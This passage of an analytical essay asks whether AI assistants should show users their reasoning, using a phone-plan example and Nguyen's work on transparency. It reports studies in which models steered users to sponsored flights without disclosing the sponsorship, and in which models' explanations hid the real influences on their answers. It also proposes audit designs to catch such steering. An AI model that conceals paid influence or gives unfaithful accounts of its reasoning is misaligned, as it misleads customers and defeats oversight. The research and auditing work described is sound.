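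Reasoning traces often omit what decided an answer, so a trace that shows no wrongdoing doesn't rule it out. But Premise 1 requires only that traces sometimes reveal wrongdoing, and the investigators who reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face found traces useful for that reason.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on who reads the trace. Most users don't want to inspect traces, and each sees only their own conversations. Suppose one trace in 1,000 mentions the retailer's instruction, one user in 100 opens the trace, and one reader in ten realises what the line means. In a million conversations, about one user would discover the instruction. An auditor who can recognise such a line on sight and reads 3,000 traces chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

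In 100 million conversations, about 100 users would notice an odd line in the assistant's reasoning. These numbers are invented, and larger ones would strengthen the case for showing reasoning to the public. Users also look at things that no auditor thought to check, but a user who has seen one odd line can't tell whether it reflects a policy or an accident. An auditor can count how often the assistant recommends Plan B to people who would pay less on Plan A, and check whether it mentions surprise charges only when that favours Plan B.

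Users of most assistants see only a summary of the reasoning, and Asimov's Addendum notes that outsiders have few tools to check such summaries. An auditor with access to the full traces and the company's test records could learn things that no display would reveal, such as which measure the company used to choose the display.

Even users who notice a problem may be unable to fix it. Nguyen distinguishes transparency, which makes information available, from accountability, a formal process for judging failures and imposing sanctions. A customer who reads about the instruction can cancel the contract and post a screenshot. Public embarrassment sometimes makes companies change, but it works best for faults that a screenshot can show. A regulator can demand records and impose a fine, and complaints from users help it decide what to investigate.

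Giving access to auditors also makes it easier to limit how the traces are reused. Nguyen distinguishes information released for assessment from information released for reuse, and warns that once information is public, others can repurpose it. For example, a provider that publishes traces so that people can judge its assistant also lets rivals train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. An auditor can assess the traces under a contract that forbids reuse.

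The public then has to trust the auditors. Nguyen argues that the same problem recurs with expert regulators, because the public can't follow their work either. Regulators may also go easy on an industry that could later employ them. His partial answer comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who suggests tracing a line of trust between neighbouring fields. For example, the public can see that bridges stay up, so it trusts the engineers, who trust the materials scientists, who trust the physicists.

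A regulator could test auditors by planting secret commercial instructions in a sample of assistants, without telling the auditors which ones, and publishing how many they found. People who have never read a reasoning trace could understand the result.

Auditors would guard against systematic misconduct at least as well as universal display, and usually better. But they wouldn't help a customer who is choosing a phone plan tonight and whose assistant has misread 12 GB as 2 GB. So a provider can't use an auditor as a reason to stop showing users its assistant's reasoning.

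### Reasons made for outsiders

Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument, in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that people become less truthful when they know their words will be made public. Head teachers and employers, for example, may write bland, uninformative references. Nguyen thinks the damage can also extend to what people do.

One of his cases is the US National Endowment for the Arts. Members of Congress suspected it of nepotism and accused it of mishandling money because the plays it supported had sold few tickets. Anyone can understand ticket sales, but it takes some expertise to assess the agency's real reasons for supporting a play, such as its originality.

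Nguyen describes several ways experts may respond to such pressure. In what he calls Deception, they choose as before and invent acceptable reasons afterwards. In Limitation, they use their own judgement but only among options they can defend in public, such as plays that will sell a decent number of tickets. In Guidance, they adopt the public standard as their own and pick plays for their box-office potential. He considers Deception the least intrusive, because the experts still do their jobs properly.

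Applied to assistants, the argument looks like this.

1. Some of the real reasons for an assistant's answers are not reasons its users can assess.
2. Displaying its reasoning creates pressure to offer reasons that users will accept.
3. That pressure distorts the displayed reasons, and can distort the answers too.
4. A distorted display is worse than none.
5. Providers should therefore not display the reasoning.

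Nguyen supplies the pattern for premises 1 to 3. He doesn't argue for premise 4, but nothing follows about hiding the reasoning without it.

Premise 1 holds at least as well for models as for people. Nguyen's example of unspoken expertise is a paediatrician who can tell at a glance from a baby's skin, movement and eye contact that it is ill. The paediatrician could name some of these signs, whereas a model's underlying computation contains no sentences. But the premise doesn't apply to everything in an answer, since users can tell whether the assistant understood the request.

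For a model, the pressure in premise 2 has to come from training, since a model doesn't fear a hostile committee. Suppose an assistant is good at spotting fraudulent emails from dozens of slight cues, none convincing alone. Users see its reasoning and give low ratings to warnings that lack a clear explanation. If the provider trains the model on those ratings, it may learn to warn people only when it can point to a spelling mistake or a strange address. Its explanations will improve, but it will miss more of the careful frauds. This is Limitation. If the model then came to treat spelling mistakes as the defining sign of fraud, that would be Guidance.

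If the provider keeps users' ratings away from the model that answers, the pressure to please users falls on the summariser instead. In Nguyen's terms, this replaces Guidance with Deception, because the answers stay good but the reasons on screen are the ones users like. That is reasonable for someone who only wants good answers, but bad for someone who reads the reasons to judge those answers.

One possible reason to doubt premise 3 is that much of Nguyen's evidence concerns scores, such as university rankings, whereas a reasoning trace is ordinary prose. In research he cites, American law school administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against their other values, but within a decade most seemed to have made the rankings their main goal. A single number encourages this shift in a way prose doesn't. But thumbs-up ratings and return rates assign a number to the trace, and a provider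 can train on that number directly.

The argument for premise 4 is that a plausible false reason can stop people from looking for the real one. The counterargument is that hiding the reasoning removes any chance of noticing an error in it. Suppose users would accept 60 of 100 wrong answers if they saw no reasoning. Showing a calculation might help them catch 20 of those errors but persuade them to accept ten of the 40 wrong answers they would have rejected, so that they accept 50 in total. A warm summary might help them catch only five and persuade them to accept 15 more, for a total of 70. Whether showing reasoning is worse than hiding it depends on which effect is larger, and the experiments suggest that this varies with how short and checkable the reasoning is.

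A misleading display also leaves a record that the user can check. A customer who kept the line "You'll pay $30 a month on Plan A" can compare it with the first bill, work out that the assistant left out one of the extra gigabytes, and complain. If the provider had shown only "Take Plan A", the customer would have no figure to compare with the bill.

Nguyen doesn't recommend secrecy either. He calls transparency "rough medicine" and accepts that people have used simple, public figures to expose real bias, for example in whom philosophy departments hired. He thinks surveillance is most justified when those being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased and the overseers are careful and well informed. A provider's profit from longer use is some reason for suspicion, but hurried users are rarely careful overseers. Nguyen prefers occasional inspection by people who understand the work, which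 fits auditing better than permanently displaying reasoning under every answer.

### Two assistants with the same answers

Suppose two companies build assistants on the same model, so the assistants give the same answers to every question, and those answers are correct. Both assistants recommend Plan A to a customer who needs 12 GB.

One assistant, Plain, displays an accurate trace of its reasoning: "10 GB included. 2 GB over at $5 each, $10. Total $35, against $40. Equal at 13 GB." The other, Warm, displays "I want you to have a plan that suits the way you live, so I've gone through both of these with real care." Warm's provider chose this text from the 40 it tried because it brought the most users back within a week.

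Nobody overpays, so any objection to Warm must be about something other than price. One way to identify it is the *publicity test*, which is whether the provider could openly state why it shows this text and not another. Immanuel Kant proposed an early version in 1795, arguing that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can't survive being made public.

Plain's provider could print above the text, "We show this because it is how the assistant worked out the answer," without changing how customers read it. Warm's provider would have to print, "We show this because people who read it come back more often," and customers who read that would stop treating the text as information about the answer.

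On Susser and colleagues' account, Warm's provider manipulates a customer only if the hidden purpose affects a decision, such as whether to return. A customer who would have returned anyway has not been manipulated, though the practice is still manipulative. On Klenk's account, the provider acts manipulatively whatever the effect on the customer, because it chose the text without caring whether it revealed any reasons.

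Warm's provider could add the full calculation to its friendly sentence and tell customers, "We show the calculation so that you can check it, and we chose the friendliest wording that contained it." Few customers would mind, just as users don't mind an affectionate tone they asked a companion app for. Klenk's account can also allow this, since he tentatively suggests that the wish to reveal reasons need not be the only or main motive, as long as it would have led to the same choice across a range of circumstances. If the provider kept showing the calculation even when doing so lowered the return rate, its wish to inform was real.

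In the opposite case, Plain's provider keeps the dull trace only because its live tests showed that arithmetic looks rigorous and brings people back. The text is the same as before and just as useful tonight. But the provider fails the publicity test, and the customer has no assurance that it will keep the sums after the next live test.

The test has a weakness that Nguyen's argument predicts. A provider that must give a public reason for its display will look for one that the public will accept. Warm's provider could say, "Users tell us they find this more helpful," and that may be true. But the statement is useful only if it names the measure used to choose among the 40 texts and somebody outside the company compares it with the test records. If an accurate text scored well for helpfulness and the company dropped it because fewer people came back, the records will contradict a claim that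 the choice was based on helpfulness.

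## What an assistant could show, and what the law requires

A provider that wants to be honest with its customers still has to choose what to show with an answer. Plain's provider shows the steps of a calculation, but a provider could also show the evidence for the answer, how uncertain it is, the case against it, or any payment or instruction that influenced it. Someone choosing a phone plan could use each of these in a different way.

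| Shown with the answer | What the customer can do with it | How to verify it | How an engagement incentive could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: "2 GB over at $5 each brings Plan A to $35" | Redo the sum | Recalculate from the tariff | The provider swaps the sum for signs of effort |
| Evidence: a link to the tariff | Check the price and look for other charges | Open the link and see if it supports the claim | The provider picks links that reassure people |
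| Uncertainty: "Above 13 GB, Plan B is cheaper" | Look up last month's data use | Compare stated confidence with how often such answers are right | The provider drops doubts that send customers away |
| An argument against: "A 14 GB month would cost you $5 more on Plan A" | Weigh the drawback | Ask an independent reviewer for the main drawback and see if the display includes it | The provider picks a feeble drawback, or keeps adding new ones to prolong the chat |
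| An influence: "Plan B's network pays us" | Discount the advice or look elsewhere | Check contracts and payment records | The provider leaves it out or words it vaguely |

One answer isn't enough to check whether an assistant's level of confidence is accurate. Checking whether the company has disclosed every payment requires access to its records.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues compared explanations with sources. They gave 308 adults in the United States eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Each answer came alone, with a paragraph of supporting detail, with three clickable sources, or with both.

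| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong. Without help, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

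Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Appropriate reliance requires the second pattern, although people still accepted two thirds of the wrong answers. The links were real and mostly accurate, so the result doesn't apply to an assistant that cites broken or irrelevant pages.

Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people got the answer right 37.0% of the time if they clicked, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

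Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions arose by chance, and the three questions where they appeared may have differed from the others in other ways.

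In the experiment, 71.4% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask when Theta gave only a correct answer, compared with 28.2% when it also gave an explanation. A provider would therefore have a reason to leave out the explanation if it counted messages, but would keep it if it counted satisfied customers.

When an assistant links to a whole document, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents software that splits an AI's answer into single claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. The software marks claims with no support and lists points from the papers that the answer left out.

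In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers at NASA edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary citations. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but made no detectable difference to how much they relied on the drafts. Reliance averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, on a scale where 1 means the researcher changed nothing. The researchers also found PaperTrail harder to use.

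The researchers describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour. They may be right, but the study was small and could easily have missed a moderate change. They also excluded 12 other people, some because the system was too slow for them to engage with it. The amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance, since someone who checked every claim and found it sound would rightly leave the draft alone. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and one admitted they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

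PaperTrail also depends on software that makes mistakes. In a test, it found 88% of the claims that people had marked by hand, so a reader who sees no warning can't assume that every claim was checked.

### Doubts and drawbacks

If an assistant is right 80% of the time and puts "80% sure" beside every answer, the figure is correct on average but doesn't help anyone tell the good answers from the bad ones. It would be more useful to mark some answers 95% and others 40%. An auditor could then check each group. Out of 1,000 answers marked 95%, about 950 should be right.

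Kim and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, only some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on AI appropriately. For the phone customer, a condition is probably more useful than a percentage. If the assistant says "Plan A is cheaper unless you use more than 13 GB," the customer knows that their data use could change the answer and can check it on an old bill.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants judged answers about as well when they saw arguments for and against them as when they saw the full trace. But a model required to object will do so even when the answer is sound, so the display should also indicate how much the objection matters. For example, a $5 risk in an unusually heavy month is a weak reason to reject Plan A.

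### A recommendation with a payment behind it

None of this tells the customer whether somebody paid for the recommendation. Suppose the customer now asks a shop's assistant for a phone under $300 with long battery life, and it recommends the X1, which costs $280. The Y2 costs $190 and its battery lasts longer, but the X1's maker pays the shop $20 for each X1 sold. The shop could put any of these beside the recommendation.

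| Display | What the customer sees |
|---|---|
| Fluent trace | "You want long battery life for under $300. The X1 lasts all day, charges fast and has strong reviews, so it's a safe choice." |
| Sources | Links to the X1's specifications, a magazine review and an independent battery test of both phones |
| Disclosure | "The X1's maker pays us $20 for each one we sell. Without that payment, we would have put the Y2 first." |

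Everything in the fluent trace could be true and the customer would still learn nothing about the payment. Experiments with flight bookings suggest that assistants often leave such payments out of their answers too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models standing instructions that encouraged but didn't force them to favour sponsoring airlines. Eighteen recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much. In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

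A raw trace might reveal more than the answer does. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this by accident when they repeated the flight tests in *Just Ask for a Table*. They used a second model to judge whether each reply concealed the sponsorship, and at first they let it read the reasoning as well as the reply. It reported concealment in only 3% of cases, though the original study had led them to expect about 96%. The traces repeated the heading "Sponsoring Partners:" from the instructions, and the judge counted this as disclosure even though the user hadn't been told.

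Those traces would have given a suspicious reader evidence that the model had received the instruction, but not that the instruction determined the recommendation. A summariser could also remove that evidence.

Whether a reasoning trace mentions a payment may also depend on how information about the payment reaches the model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compares hints about a preference in the user's message with hints returned by a tool, such as an email search. Whether the trace mentioned the hint varied with where the hint appeared and how directly it stated the preference.

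In a shop, the payment could also affect the results before the model starts to reason. If the product search sorts phones by commission and passes on only the top three, the model may never receive any information about the $20, in which case even a perfectly faithful trace would leave it out.

The sources could show that the recommendation is poor, since the Y2 lasted longer in the battery test. They wouldn't show why the shop recommended the X1, and the shop could leave out the link to the test.

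Only the disclosure would reliably expose the payment, and only if the model doesn't write it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning traces, which changed their answers, and then asked the models to explain the change. With the most extreme insertions, the models' explanations omitted the real influence more than 90% of the time. A model's assurance that no payment affected its advice is therefore weak evidence. The shop's ordinary software can write the first sentence of the disclosure from payment records and produce the second by running the ranking again without the payment.

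Showing customers that a product is sponsored doesn't necessarily protect them from being steered toward it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored. The table shows three of the study's five groups. The last column gives a score for how accurately people identified the promoted books. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

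| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

The labels and the warning helped people notice the promotion, but the fall in sponsored choices was small enough to be due to chance. People may not have minded, since a sponsored book can still be a good read. The labels also didn't identify a better alternative. A disclosure that names the Y2 gives the customer another option, but none of these experiments tested that kind of disclosure.

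Customers can also protect themselves to some extent. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across ten open models, this cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. The paper's title credits the table, but asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut them to 2.4%, so the price rule probably accounted for most of the drop. Such a request only helps customers who know what they want and whose assistant has a complete list of flights.

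### Who sees the reasoning, and when

Providers can also choose when to show information and to whom. Fernandes and colleagues recommend that an assistant draw out the user's own reasoning before showing its own, but they didn't compare this with an assistant that skips that step. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested something similar in a 2021 experiment, in which 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

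People can still be persuaded after forming their own opinion. In the hiring experiment, everyone made their own decision first, and those who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more often. Asking for an opinion first also takes time and works badly for some questions, because many people ask an assistant when they have no opinion. A phone shop could instead ask what matters most to the customer, such as a low bill or no surprises. It would have to make sure the question was for the customer's benefit, since each extra question also prolongs the conversation.

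Showing reasoning on request is cheaper, and ChatGPT and Claude already do it with expandable sections. It keeps the screen clear for people who only want an answer. But if most people ignore the reasoning, as most of Kim and colleagues' participants ignored the links, it protects only those who were already suspicious. A provider could then cite the low number of clicks as a reason to remove it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing a simple indicator first and the details on demand, which might get more people to look, but they haven't tested this.

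A provider could let each user choose to see the full trace, a summary or nothing. This would satisfy the Google users who wanted their traces back. It would also make distillation easier, and the provider would have to filter dangerous content and other people's data from the traces. The default setting would matter a lot, because many users never change it. None of the experiments described here offered people this choice. A provider could test the settings by giving new users different defaults at random and measuring how well each group catches mistakes. It couldn't learn much by comparing users who chose their own settings, because those who want full traces probably know more to begin with.

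The remaining design gives the full traces to independent auditors. Salvi and colleagues point out that these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. A workable audit of the phone shop might go like this:

1. The shop stores each request with the trace, the text on the screen and any payment linked to the recommended product.
2. The auditor, not the shop, picks a random sample of the requests.
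3. The auditor checks whether the text on the screen leaves out payments or instructions that the records contain.
4. The auditor runs the same requests again with the payments removed and counts how often the recommendation changes.

The last step works even if the traces are unfaithful, because it compares recommendations, not reasons. A paired test like this can give a clear result. Maier and colleagues' results include 1,000 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they also asked for a table. In 465 pairs, only the version that didn't ask for a table produced a sponsored recommendation, while in 6 pairs, only the version that asked for one did.

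Audits cost money, and traces can contain medical or family details that users never meant a stranger to read. The auditor also has to be independent of the company that pays for the work. There is good evidence that paired tests can detect sponsorship, but these studies contain no evidence that the prospect of an audit makes providers behave better.

### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly regulated what a business must disclose about itself and its advertisers, rather than how an assistant reasons. The table describes the main rules as adopted.

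| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | | |
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact with people | People must know that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | A clear explanation, on request, of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
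| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | Online platforms that carry ads | A label on each ad, with the name of whoever paid for it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms that use recommender systems | The main criteria for recommendations, set out in the terms and conditions |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Businesses that deal with consumers | Clear disclosure if someone paid for a higher place in search results |
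| **United States** | | |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Most businesses | No deceptive or unfair practices |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | A notice that the companion is AI, if a reasonable person could think it was human |
| Utah's HB 452 (2025) | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Labels on ads, and disclosure of any sponsorship |

None of these rules requires an assistant to show its reasoning trace, or even a summary of it.

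The AI Act's "transparency" duties are narrower than the word suggests. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* divides Article 50 into four obligations, covering interactive AI, synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that older systems got extra time to label synthetic content, but not to meet the duty towards people who interact with AI directly. The phone shop would meet that duty by telling customers that its assistant is AI.

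Article 86 comes closest to a right to reasons, but it doesn't cover advice about phone plans. It applies to decisions in areas the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, education and credit checks, and the organisation that made the decision has to explain it. Goodwin reports that the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it may be of little practical use before then.

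EU data protection law already gives people some rights over automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. By the same logic, showing a user twenty thousand tokens of raw reasoning might not be enough either.

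The Digital Services Act's rules on interfaces and recommendations apply to online platforms, which store information for their users and distribute it to the public. An online marketplace fits that description more clearly than a private conversation with an assistant does. Where Article 27 applies, a general statement such as "we rank phones by price, reviews and commission" could satisfy it without telling the customer which of these factors put the X1 first.

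Article 25 also leaves out practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. A misleading sales display would therefore usually come under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. This ban could apply to the X1, but a court would have to decide whether an assistant's single recommendation counts as a search result.

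Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can face yearly independent audits and requests for data from approved researchers. These audits and requests concern the service's compliance and its risks to society, and don't entitle the public to see an assistant's reasoning traces.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Paying too much for a phone would probably not count as significant harm.

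In the United States, the general ban on deception matters most for the shop. Wu and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission considers an apparently objective ranking deceptive if it doesn't disclose that payments affected it. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, called its rankings unbiased although companies could pay for better positions, and it settled with the agency over this in 2020. A shop that presented the X1 as its impartial choice would take a similar risk.

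State laws on chatbots cover narrower groups. California's law also requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement. Utah's law comes closer to the disclosure about the X1, but it covers only chatbots that offer something like therapy.

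These rules give a cautious provider a reason to show less. If the shop's assistant displays "I compared every phone we sell" when it compared only three, the shop has made a false statement that a regulator could pursue. If the shop shows no reasoning, it makes no such statement. It would still have to disclose the $20 wherever the law on paid rankings applies, but it could do that in one line and hide the rest of the assistant's reasoning.
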